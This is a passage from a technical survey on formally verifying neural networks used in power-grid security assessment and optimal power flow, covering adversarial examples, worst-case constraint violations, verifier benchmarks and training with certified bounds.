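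A grid that respects all these limits can still be unstable. Small disturbances constantly make generators swing against one another, and these swings must die out. Engineers test whether they do, a property called small-signal stability, by linearising the equations of motion around the operating point. A disturbance then evolves as a sum of terms proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$, where $t$ is time and each $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the linearised system's matrix. A term shrinks only if the real part of its $\lambda$ is negative, so the grid is small-signal stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

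These checks are quick for one operating point. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds for one outage on a 300-bus grid and about 3 seconds for all of the roughly 268 credible line outages. But an operator may want to compare thousands of combinations of wind and demand. Checking pairs of outages takes longer, since 268 lines form 35,778 pairs, which would take about seven minutes per operating point at the same speed. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes a complete check of larger combinations as infeasible in routine operation.

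A trained classifier is much faster than the conventional calculation. On a 14-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis measured 0.22 seconds per operating point for the conventional calculation, including small-signal stability, and 0.00007 seconds for a neural network. At those speeds, checking 10,000 operating points would take about 37 minutes with the conventional calculation and less than a second with the network.

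### Two questions about an operating point

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis scale each input from 0 (its lowest possible value) to 1 (its highest), so a change of 1% means 1% of that input's range. The network has two outputs, $y_1$ for "safe" and $y_2$ for "unsafe", and a tie counts as unsafe.

They ask first whether the decision can change within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a reference point $x_0$. If the network classifies $x_0$ as safe, they solve

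$$\min_x \; y_1 - y_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

A positive minimum proves that the network classifies every point in the box as safe. They also ask for the smallest change that alters the decision:

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon} \; \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad y_2 \ge y_1.$$

The solution is the distance to the nearest input with a different decision, so all closer inputs get the same decision as $x_0$. Both problems are mixed-integer linear programmes that use the same ReLU encoding as Tjeng and colleagues. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine suggests repeating the second calculation from many reference points so operators can see how the network behaves across a large part of its input range.

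Neither calculation involves the grid itself, so only a comparison with the conventional calculation can show whether the network's answer is right.

### The nine-bus grid

The first test grid had nine buses, three generators and a wind farm. The network's four inputs were the output of two generators, the output of the wind farm (up to 300 MW) and one uncertain load (up to 200 MW). The third generator made up any difference between supply and demand, so the four inputs determined its output. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis spread 10,000 operating points over the input range and labelled each using DC power flow, considering six possible line outages. They trained on 8,500 points and kept 1,500 for testing.

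A network with three layers of 50 ReLUs classified 98.3% of the test points correctly, compared with 90.7% for a network with a single layer of 150. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then removed 80% of the three-layer network's weights by repeatedly setting the smallest ones to zero and retraining. Accuracy fell to 97.8%, but the number of unsafe points classified as safe rose from 11 to 15, out of 1,174.

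The sparse network was much faster to verify. Finding the smallest change that alters a decision took 5.5 seconds on average for the full network and 0.3 seconds for the sparse one. One harder question, about the region around zero generation and load, took 473 seconds for the full network and 2.1 seconds for the sparse one.

That question also shows how a correct proof can reveal an error in a network. The solver proved that the sparse network classifies every point within 32.7% of the zero point as safe, but dense sampling had found an unsafe operating point at a distance of 31.7%. The network therefore misclassifies at least one point in the proved region.

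Proofs about the whole input range also need to exclude impossible inputs. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis asked for the highest wind output at which the network still classifies some combination of the other inputs as safe. The true limit, from a conventional optimisation, is 92.5% of capacity, or 277.5 MW. The solver returned 97.4% for the full network and 99.1% for the sparse one, by setting generation and load to zero and sending all the wind power to the third generator. A generator cannot absorb that much power. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore added the power balance as a constraint:

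$$P_1^{\min} \le \text{total load} - \text{wind} - P_2 - P_3 \le P_1^{\max},$$

where $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ are the outputs of the three generators. With it, the answers were 90.3% and 89.0%, so both networks were slightly too cautious about wind instead of far too permissive.

### Telling errors from correct changes

A changed decision near a reference point can be correct. Suppose security depends only on wind output, the grid is secure up to 60% of wind capacity, and the network switches to "unsafe" at 58%. An increase of 4 points from 55% leads to 59%, where the network wrongly answers "unsafe", but the same increase from 57% leads to 61%, where that answer is correct.

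Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore ran the conventional calculation on each altered input that the solver returned, and counted only the wrong answers as adversarial examples. The shares they report are minimums, because they checked only one input per box and could miss errors elsewhere in it. In the second case above, the box also contains 59%, where the network is wrong, but the solver would return 61% if the network favours "unsafe" more strongly as the wind rises.

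The sparse nine-bus network misclassified 2.2% of test points before any inputs were changed. Changes of up to 1% of each input's range produced adversarial examples for another 1.3%, and changes of up to 10% for 2.9%.

They then searched the training data in the same way and found 1,152 adversarial examples, which they added to the training set with the correct labels before retraining the network. They left out the test points, since training on them would have invalidated the later test. Accuracy on the test set rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of adversarial examples fell from 1.3% to 0.7% for changes of up to 1%, and from 2.9% to 0.9% for changes of up to 10%.

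For changes larger than 1%, the decision could flip for about as many test points as before. But more of these flips were correct, because the altered input had crossed the true security boundary. Counting only changed decisions would have missed most of this improvement.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from using adversarial examples in particular. Pulina and Tacchella had made a comparison with networks retrained on random examples, but Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis report none, so 1,152 ordinary points near the boundary might also have helped. They retrained only once, though they suggest that further rounds could improve the network more.

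### Larger grids and stricter criteria

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis repeated the tests on a 14-bus grid and two versions of a 162-bus grid. The table gives their results for networks with 80% of the weights removed.

| Grid | Criterion | Inputs | Test accuracy | Adversarial examples, changes up to 1% | Changes up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | N-1, DC | 4 | 97.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 9-bus, retrained | N-1, DC | 4 | 99.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
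| 14-bus | N-1, AC, and small-signal stability | 4 | 99.8% | under 1% | – |
| 162-bus | N-1, DC | 17 | 99.4% | under 1% | 4.3% |
| 162-bus | N-1, AC, with uncertain wind and load | 29 | 90.5% | 31.6% | – |

The 14-bus figures overstate the network's performance because only 15 of the 1,500 test points were safe. As Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis point out, a network that classified every point as unsafe would have been 99.0% accurate. The trained network did better than that, correctly classifying 12 of the 15 safe points and all of the unsafe ones. The search found adversarial examples near three of the safe points. All three were false alarms, which waste an operator's time but do not hide a danger.

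For the 162-bus grid with DC power flow, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis could verify the network only after removing some of its weights. The network had four layers of 100 ReLUs, and the grid had to survive the loss of any of 24 critical lines to count as safe. They looked for the smallest change from zero generator output at which the network classified the grid as safe. The solver had not found it after 50 minutes with the full network, but took 22 seconds with the sparse network and the power balance included.

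Including the power balance increased the distance to the nearest point that the network classifies as safe from 59.4% to 65.2%. The true distance to the nearest secure point is 66.2%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis consider this reasonably close, but the small gap is dangerous because the network classifies an insecure point as safe.

The network for AC power flow did much worse. It classified 609 of 13,944 unsafe test points as safe, and changes of 0.1% produced adversarial examples for 4.2% of the test points. This is partly because Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis concentrated their samples near the security boundary, where a small change matters most. They did so because secure operating points were too rare to find by sampling the whole input range. The 31.6% in the table therefore describes difficult operating points and would probably be lower for a typical day's operation, but a network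 meant to screen critical cases has to work near the boundary.

### Choosing generator settings that pass the check

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) states that exact methods based on mixed-integer programmes are mostly limited to moderately sized networks and linear constraints. Su and Zhao (2024) instead used α,β-CROWN in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, and made verification part of the decision about how to run the grid.

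Their subject is transient stability, or whether the generators stay in step after a large disturbance such as a short circuit. They measure it by an index based on $\delta$, the largest angle in degrees that opens up between any two generators' rotors:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{360 - \delta}{360 + \delta}.$$

A higher index means a more stable grid. Simulating the fault takes from several seconds to tens of seconds, while a neural network can estimate the result in less than 0.01 seconds. Su and Zhao trained one network to estimate the index and another to classify operating points as stable or unstable. The classifier was 99.15% accurate.

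The test grid represented part of South Carolina and had 500 buses, 60 generators and 206 loads. Su and Zhao took 1,000 random operating points and let every input vary by 5%. A quick search found a differently classified input within that range for 63.4% of the points. α,β-CROWN proved that the classification of another 36.2% cannot change, and 0.4% remained undecided. Each point took 0.2 seconds on average.

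The 63.4% that Su and Zhao call unsafe are only cases where the network's answer changed. They did not check each change against a simulation, as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had done with power flow calculations. Some changes may be correct responses to a real loss of stability, and others may be errors.

Preventive control means adjusting generators in advance so that the grid would survive a fault. Su and Zhao's method searches for the cheapest settings whose estimated index exceeds a required minimum. α,β-CROWN then checks whether the classification stays "stable" if renewable output varies by up to 20%, other generators by up to 8% and loads by up to 10%. The method raises the required minimum and searches again if the check fails, and lowers the minimum to save money if it succeeds.

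Without the check, the cheapest settings cost \$19,035.60, with an index of 61.3. Su and Zhao simulated hundreds of random variations and found two in which the grid became unstable. The check failed at a required index of 61.9 but succeeded at 63.3, for \$19,057.80, and at 64.7, for \$19,102.40. At 67.5, no settings satisfied all the other constraints. The final choice, the settings at 63.3, moved 25.5 MW from one generator to another and cost \$22.20 (about 0.1%) more than the unchecked settings.

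This is a small sacrifice if the guarantee holds for the real grid. α,β-CROWN proved only that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout this box, and a classifier that is wrong for 0.85% of test points could be wrong somewhere in the box too. Su and Zhao also simulated many more random variations of the final settings and found all of them stable, which is good evidence, but sampling can't prove that every variation is stable.

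The box also includes cases where every generator's output falls while every load rises, because no power-balance constraint excludes combinations that cannot occur. Xu and Wang (2024) lead a project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that aims to build physical laws such as power balance into α,β-CROWN. They say the lack of formal verification for networks of this kind is an obstacle to using them safely.

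### Stability functions that apply to many grids

A classifier trained on one grid may be useless after engineers add a power line. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) tried to avoid this in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* by training a network to learn an energy function, a relative of the Lyapunov functions that prove a controller stable. The function's value must never rise as the grid's state changes after a fault. If the fault leaves the grid with too little energy to leave the basin around its resting state, the grid will settle into that state.

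Han and colleagues built the function from nine small networks, one for each type of bus, line or pair of buses. A grid's total energy is the sum of their outputs over all its parts, so the same nine networks can work for grids of any size and layout with the same types of parts.

For small grids, at first those with 6 to 15 buses, Han and colleagues used a solver to search the whole permitted range of states and parameters for a case in which the energy rises. The search allowed a very slight rise near a resting state. They found that the computation needed for this search grew steeply with grid size. For medium-sized grids, starting at 50 buses, they checked many samples instead. They added any counterexample to the training data, along with 99 points around it.

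They argue that the shared networks make a guarantee for the medium-sized grids "almost assured". Their own training process gives reason for caution, because three times a function that had passed every check on the training grids failed on grids it had not seen, and they had to add new layouts and continue training. The final version passed on 50 small grids and on 100 grids with at least 200 buses, where they tested 100 million samples per grid. It also behaved correctly in 4,000 simulated faults on four other grids. The evidence for large grids is extensive but does not include a proof.

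Han and colleagues also trained networks to learn stability conditions for microgrids, which are small local grids, and checked the conditions only by sampling. When a condition learned on a 4-bus microgrid was applied to one with 123 buses, only 7% of the cases it classified as stable were stable. The condition learned on the 123-bus microgrid made no errors on samples from the two smaller microgrids. When a single bus was removed from the 123-bus microgrid, that condition still held in 40 of 42 cases.

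*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) applies a method between sampling and proof to railway power supplies. It checks a learned stability function on a mesh of points and requires a safety margin at each. The margin depends on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change between points. If the margin is large enough, the stability condition also holds between the mesh points. However, the constant is only estimated, and the guarantee would be invalid if the estimate were below the true value.

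### Outages without a separate network for each

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026) handles outages with one network trained only on the intact grid. Losing a line has the same effect on the rest of the grid as keeping it and changing the power injected at its two ends by the right amount. That amount depends on the voltages after the outage, which the network is supposed to predict. So the method starts with a guess, computes the injections, runs the network to get new voltages, and repeats until the voltages stop changing.

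Such a loop could also run forever. Rahman and colleagues prove that it settles if each pass keeps the voltages within a set range and shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. Both conditions follow from a limit on how strongly the network's output reacts to its input, which they calculate using semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices.

The analysis of a 118-bus grid covered the 177 lines whose loss would not cut the grid in two. The bound satisfied the shrinking condition for all but three of these lines, and the loop settled in practice for those three too. The certificate shows only that the method reaches an answer, which may be wrong. In tests, errors for many outages were close to those for the intact grid, but they were larger for outages of the lines to which the network reacts most strongly.

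The method took 3.9 seconds for 17,700 cases, a modest gain over the 4.7 seconds taken by the fastest conventional AC method. However, the network ran on a graphics processor, while the conventional method ran on an ordinary one.

### Auditing a fast screen

Manoharan uses a screening method that ranks all outages by predicted danger. He leaves this method unverified, runs the full AC calculation on a random sample of the outages, and uses the results to decide how far down the ranking an operator can safely stop checking. The screening method in his tests is a linear formula, but it could also be a neural network because the guarantee does not depend on how the method works.

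If more than 15% of the outages below some danger score would overload a line, the chance that 15 randomly chosen ones are all harmless is less than $0.85^{15}$, or about 9%. So 15 harmless results support the claim, with at least 90% confidence, that at most 15% of these outages would overload a line. The full method tests several cut-offs and sample sizes, so it needs a somewhat larger sample.

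Manoharan tested this on a 1,354-bus grid after a change in how the grid was run. Of the outages that the linear screen skipped on its own, 33.5% would have overloaded a line. Adding a 10% safety margin did not help, and a threshold based on past data raised the share to 67.1%. Adding the audit lowered it to 1.1% but required running 47% of the full calculations.

This limit is far weaker than N-1 security, under which no listed outage may cause an overload. Manoharan therefore says the method cannot replace a full check where policy requires one. Stricter limits also need larger samples. At a limit of 1%, the method had to check every outage on the 118-bus and 300-bus grids, so it saved no checks.

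The savings also depend on how the grid is run. On a heavily loaded 300-bus grid, Manoharan replaced the usual way of sharing out generation with a controller that minimised cost and ignored outages. The share of outages that would overload a line rose from 30% to 61%. The audit kept that share at 4.3% among skipped outages, but only by running 84% of the full calculations.

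## 2020 to 2026: networks that set generator output

Unlike security classifiers, which evaluate generator settings that someone else has chosen, some networks produce the settings themselves, so an error can push a generator or a line past its limit. Engineers can write these limits as formulas, which helps verification because a proof can then cover the grid's limits as well as whether the network's output stays the same.

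### The cheapest settings within the limits

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that respect a grid's physical limits. The AC form uses the full, non-linear power flow equations, so a solver may settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Engineers often solve the simpler DC form instead:

$$\min_{p,\,\theta}\; c^\top p \quad \text{subject to} \quad p - d = B\theta, \quad |F\theta| \le f^{\max}, \quad p^{\min} \le p \le p^{\max}.$$

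Here $p$ lists the generator outputs, $d$ the loads, $\theta$ the voltage angles at the buses and $c$ the cost of each generator's power. $B$ and $F$ are fixed matrices that describe the lines. The equation balances power at every bus, and the inequalities keep lines and generators within their limits. The objective and constraints are linear, so solvers handle the problem well.

But as in security assessment, operators need answers for many scenarios quickly. A neural network trained on solved examples can predict the settings directly from the loads. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which such a network was about 100 times faster than a conventional DC solver. However, ordinary training does not ensure that the network's output stays within the limits.

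### Why samples miss the worst load pattern

The worst-case violation is the largest amount by which a network's output can break a limit anywhere in the input region. For generator limits, with $\hat p_i(d)$ as the network's setting for generator $i$ and $D$ as the set of permitted load patterns, it is

$$\nu = \max_{d \in D}\; \max_i\; \max\bigl(\hat p_i(d) - p_i^{\max},\; p_i^{\min} - \hat p_i(d),\; 0\bigr).$$

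Both the average over test cases and the maximum over a large sample can be tiny while $\nu$ is large. Suppose a cheap generator can produce up to 80 MW and an expensive one supplies the rest. For a total load of $t$ megawatts, the cheap one should produce $t - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 80)$. If training gets one weight slightly wrong, the network might compute $t - 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 80)$ instead. At a load of 100 MW, it would set the cheap generator to 82 MW, 2 MW more than it can produce.

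Suppose the load consists of 42 customers with equal maximums, each using between 60% and 100% of its maximum. If they vary independently and uniformly, the highs and lows mostly cancel, and the total stays close to 80 MW. The average violation is about 0.07 MW. Even among 100,000 random patterns, the highest total is typically about 88 MW, with a violation of 0.8 MW. The worst-case violation is still 2 MW, which occurs when every customer uses its maximum.

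### Worst cases in the DC form

Venzke and colleagues measured this gap on seven test grids. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They solved the DC form for 100,000 random load patterns per grid and trained networks with three layers of 50 ReLUs. They set 80% of the networks' weights to zero. They encoded each network as a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) and used a solver to maximise the violation. The figures are averages over five networks per grid.

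| Grid | Maximum total load (MW) | Average generator violation, test set (MW) | Largest in all 100,000 samples (MW) | Computed worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 315 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 30-bus | 283 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 39-bus | 6,254 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57-bus | 1,251 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118-bus | 4,242 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162-bus | 7,239 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
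| 300-bus | 23,526 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, a network that exceeds generator limits by 8 MW on average can exceed one by almost 1,000 MW, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load. For line limits on the same grid, the worst-case violation was 511 MW, while the largest violation found by sampling was 16 MW. The one good result was for the 57-bus grid, a proof that no permitted load pattern overloads any line.

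The worst generator violation often occurred at the generator that makes up the difference between supply and demand, like the expensive one in the example. The network does not set that generator's output directly, so the generator absorbs the errors in the outputs of all the others.

A time-saving shortcut weakens these guarantees. In the MILP, Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of every ReLU that was always on or always off in the 100,000 samples, which was more than half of the units. But in the real network, one of these units might still switch at some extreme load pattern, and the MILP would misrepresent the network there. The true worst case could therefore be higher than the computed one, and the certificate for the 57-bus grid has the same weakness.

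Venzke and colleagues also computed how far the network's settings can be from the optimal ones. To include the optimal solution in the same optimisation problem, they represented it by its optimality conditions, written as linear constraints and yes-or-no choices. On the 118-bus grid, one generator's setting could be wrong by 266% of that generator's range, compared with 35% in the samples. The extra cost was at most 3.8%. For the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver had not finished after three hours.

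The worst load patterns all lay at the edge of the permitted range. Venzke and colleagues therefore kept the trained networks but narrowed the load range for the proof from 60%–100% to 68%–92%. Every worst case on the three grids they examined fell to below a fifth of its earlier value. A developer can apply this by training a network on a wider range of loads than it will meet in service. The upper end of the training range is limited, because above 100% the DC form often has no solution to learn from.

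Another remedy is to use the grid's equations in training. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) did this in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* and reported smaller worst-case violations than with conventional networks on a range of test grids.

### All generator limits in one question

α,β-CROWN normally checks a simple condition on a network's output, but a grid has hundreds of limits. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, combined them using the identity

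$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

If one generator is 5 MW below its upper limit and another is 3 MW below, the smaller margin is $5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - 3) = 3$ MW. Extra layers at the end of the network can compare margins in pairs this way until only the smallest is left. If the smallest margin is never negative, no generator exceeds its upper limit.

One test used a network with 1,000 ReLUs for a 300-bus grid with 68 generator limits, and let each load vary by 25% in either direction. The network violated the grid's actual limits, which are the ones that matter to an operator. α,β-CROWN found a violation in about 6 seconds, and Gurobi found one in 35 seconds. Violations remained when the limits were raised by 10%. With limits 20% above their actual values, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that there were no violations, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour.

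Line limits are harder to verify because line flows also depend on the power balance, and α,β-CROWN could not include such equations. Chevalier and colleagues derived bounds that account for these equations through additional multipliers, similar to those in β-CROWN. They tested the bounds only on a four-bus grid and a neural network with four ReLUs.

### Products of voltages

In the AC form, the power entering the grid at a bus is a sum of products of voltages, $v^\top H v$, where the vector $v$ holds the real and imaginary parts of all bus voltages and $H$ is a fixed matrix. Adding such products to a MILP makes it much harder to solve. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid, which the solver could not complete in five hours.

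They gave three reasons why verifiers from the annual competition could not simply be used instead. The verifiers often reached no decision on problems that contain products of variables. Most of their methods suited tiny changes around one input, whereas an operator needs a guarantee for every feasible load. The verifiers also reported only whether a property held, not how large a violation could be.

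Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis studied networks that learn the power flow equations, a more basic task than OPF. Because the correct output is given by a known formula, $v^\top H v$, they could bound the network's error directly, as the maximum of $v^\top H v$ minus the network's prediction. They replaced each product $x_j x_k$ with a new variable $X_{jk}$ and required the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of actual products always is. The resulting problem is much easier to solve, but its bounds are very loose.

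The method tightens them by multiplying known inequalities together. If $x$ lies between 1 and 3, then $(x - 1)(3 - x) \ge 0$, so $x^2 \le 4x - 3$, and the method applies the same limit to the variable that stands for $x^2$. A network has too many such products to include them all, so after each round the method adds the few hundred that the current solution violates most.

After ten rounds, the bounds on errors in active power were on average 10 times as tight as Gurobi's for a 14-bus grid, given equal time, 3.7 times as tight for 57 buses, 2.2 times for 118 and 949 times for 200. Gurobi was sometimes better, particularly for reactive power on the 118-bus grid. The networks had only 25 to 100 ReLUs, yet the largest took around 40 minutes per bound, and the solver had numerical trouble in several tests. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis deliberately did not assess the size of the bounds, so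 their results do not show whether the networks were accurate enough to use.

### The ml4acopf benchmark

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory created ml4acopf, an AC-OPF benchmark for general verifiers. The first part of each network is an ordinary ReLU network that predicts the generator settings and the state of the grid from the loads. The second part uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to compute how far this prediction breaks the limits. The physics had to be inside the network because the competition's language for properties had no trigonometric functions.

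Kaulen and colleagues list four types of constraint:

- power balance at each bus
- thermal limits on lines
- active and reactive output limits of generators
- voltage limits at buses

The networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), which introduced the GenBaB extension of α,β-CROWN, describes its method as the first to support this benchmark.

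The table shows results for the 69 problems in each of the last two competitions, with the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | 2025: proved | 2025: counterexamples | 2026: proved | 2026: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 60 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 45 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 34 | 6 |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 17 | 0 |
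| SobolBox | 54 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The 54 "proofs" that SobolBox reported in 2025 were inferences from samples, and it reported none in 2026. SuperSimple proved 17 of the properties without splitting any of them into cases, so most of the others probably need branch and bound.

α,β-CROWN now solves all but one of the problems, which shows that verifiers can handle the equations. It says less about the safety of the networks. Each problem covers small changes around one load profile that is known to have a feasible solution. The proposers also chose the size of the changes and the permitted violation so that a simple attack would not find a counterexample. A proof therefore shows that the violation stays below a tolerance chosen for the benchmark, which may be looser than a grid operator would accept.

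### Putting the bound into training

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues cover the whole load range and compare two designs in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, which appeared in October 2025 and was later revised. They used test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses and loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. For each grid they generated 55,000 load patterns and kept 5,000 for testing.

The neural network predicts each generator's active power and voltage. A conventional solver then computes the rest of the grid's state, so power balances exactly at every bus.

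The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and direct formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs without a solver. This made it 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as solving AC-OPF conventionally, while the power network with its solver was 40 to 140 times as fast. Both came close to the optimal cost, with scores of at least 95.8%.

Only the voltage network can be checked against all the limits. The power network's solver repeats a calculation until the results converge, so it lacks the fixed sequence of layers that bound propagation needs. For this design, Giraud and colleagues could bound only the network's direct outputs, which are the active power and voltage of generators. They could not certify line flows, reactive power or the voltages at other buses.

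The training method adds a penalty to the usual loss. At each step, it uses CROWN to compute an upper bound on the violation of each limit over the whole load range, and the penalty is the average of these bounds. An ordinary penalty is calculated only from the load patterns in the training data.

Fast bounds need simple functions, so Giraud and colleagues enclosed the AC equations in straight-line limits. They replaced the size of a voltage or current with real part $a$ and imaginary part $b$, which is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, with

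$$\max(|a|, |b|) + 0.414 \min(|a|, |b|).$$

This upper limit is never too low and at most about 8% too high, and a similar formula gives a lower limit. To limit the product of a voltage and a current, they multiplied the known limits of the two, much as in the example with 1 and 3. Narrower limits give a tighter result. Training therefore begins with the ordinary loss, adds the penalties for voltages and line currents after 50 passes through the data, and adds those for generator output after 300.

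The penalty made little difference to the training time of the power networks. It increased the training time of the voltage networks by 12% to 42%, and the largest took 28 hours instead of 20.

### From yes or no to a certified ceiling

After training, Giraud and colleagues ran the full α,β-CROWN verifier on the exact equations. It gives yes-or-no answers, so they used a binary search to bound the worst-case violation. For example, if the violation is known to be at most 8, the verifier first tries to prove that it never exceeds 4. If the proof succeeds, the upper bound drops to 4. If the verifier instead finds a load pattern with a violation of 5, the worst case lies between 5 and 8. If it runs out of time, the upper bound stays at 8 and the program tries 6. The search stops when the gap between the bounds is small enough or after a time limit of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and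 300 seconds for the others.

The result is a certified upper limit that the true worst case cannot exceed but may be well below. The table compares this limit with the largest violation in the 5,000 test patterns. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training (rounded in the certified rows), then the figure for training with the penalty. Values are in per unit (pu), where 1 pu is the nominal voltage or, for power in such test grids, normally 100 MW.

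| Limit | 57-bus | 118-bus | 300-bus | 793-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voltage network** | | | | |
| Generator active power, sampled | 0.10 → 0.30 | 1.21 → 1.48 | 3.80 → 3.70 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| Generator active power, certified | 68.9 → 0.73 | 71.0 → 2.32 | 171.9 → 17.20 | 3,820 → 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power, sampled | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.39 → 0.54 |
| Generator reactive power, certified | 63.1 → 3.90 | 69.3 → 2.53 | 314.3 → 9.22 | 3,559 → 6.72 |
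| Line flow, sampled | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.09 → 0.08 |
| Line flow, certified | 11.0 → 0.00 | 8.3 → 0.61 | 5.3 → 0.71 | 38.3 → 2.12 |
| Bus voltage, sampled | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| Bus voltage, certified | 3.4 → 0.13 | 1.3 → 0.38 | 2.7 → 0.37 | 53.0 → 0.35 |
| **Power network** | | | | |
| Generator active power, sampled | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
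| Generator active power, certified | 2.4 → 1.31 | 6.1 → 1.14 | 29.7 → 16.50 | 38.9 → 4.11 |
| Generator voltage, certified | 1.1 → 0.02 | 0.5 → 0.00 | 2.3 → 0.10 | 2.8 → 0.09 |
| Line flow, sampled | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 1.20 → 1.77 | 0.51 → 0.47 |
| Line flow, certified | not possible | not possible | not possible | not possible |

Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC-OPF networks. For the voltage networks, they bounded the violation of every generator, line and voltage limit, but proving that the networks meet those limits would require an upper bound of zero. After the new training, only two entries in the table reach zero: line flows for the 57-bus voltage network and generator voltages for the 118-bus power network.

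Some of the remaining ceilings are too high to be useful. One allows a voltage to go 0.35 pu (35% of nominal) beyond its limit, when grids normally keep voltages within a few per cent of nominal. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling may have to come down before widespread use. They are less concerned about generators exceeding their limits, because an operator can cap the settings. But other generators then have to make up the difference, so a proof for the system in service would have to include the capping.

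The steep fall in the ceilings also overstates how much safer the networks became. For the 793-bus grid, the ceiling of 3,820 pu is about 382,000 MW, while the grid's nominal load is 13,218 MW. A ceiling that high mainly reflects loose bounds and a search that ran out of time. The sampled violations hardly changed, and several rose slightly. The new training clearly made the networks easier to bound, but it is unclear how much it reduced their true worst cases. For the retrained voltage network on the 793-bus grid, the true worst-case violation for active power is between 0.76 and 4.66 pu.

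The ceilings do not cover another weakness of the voltage network. Its predicted voltages imply loads that differ slightly from the actual ones, and a bus without a generator cannot make up the difference. On the 793-bus grid, the implied active loads matched the actual ones to 89.5% on average at individual buses, and only to 84.9% after the new training. Most of these errors cancel over the whole grid, but the remaining mismatch of 1.3% exceeded the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable. All these figures come from samples. The certificate that no line overloads on the 57-bus grid applies to the flows implied by the predicted voltages, which serve slightly different loads from the real ones.

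A voltage error of only 0.01 pu can also cause a current error of about 50 pu across a line with very low impedance. The power network avoids this because its solver computes a consistent state for each load pattern. An operator would also see any overload in that state before applying the settings, but only for that load pattern.

Narrowing the load range helped the power network much as it had helped the DC networks in 2020. As the range shrank towards a single load pattern, nearly all of the power network's ceilings fell close to zero, with at most 5% of the original value remaining. The voltage network's ceilings stayed high even for very small ranges. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear formulas linking its voltages to the limits, which keep the bounds loose.

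### Use by grid operators

In *CAREER*, an undated research proposal, Chevalier wrote that, as far as the author knew, the power industry had not yet used any of these verification methods. Published work had not gone beyond grids of about 1,000 buses. The proposal's example of a neural network that could need such a proof was developed by researchers from Amazon, Arizona State University and the grid operator ISO New England. It controls voltage by adjusting transformers and switching other equipment. Chevalier argues that engineers should ask whether it could ever cause a severe voltage violation before anyone deploys it.

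## 2020 to 2026: errors in the verifiers and proofs that can be checked

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Deployed networks and most verifiers instead use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. Many networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven.

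Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Write $\omega$ for $10^{17}$. In double precision,

$$(\omega - \omega) + 1 = 1, \qquad (\omega + 1) - \omega = 0.$$

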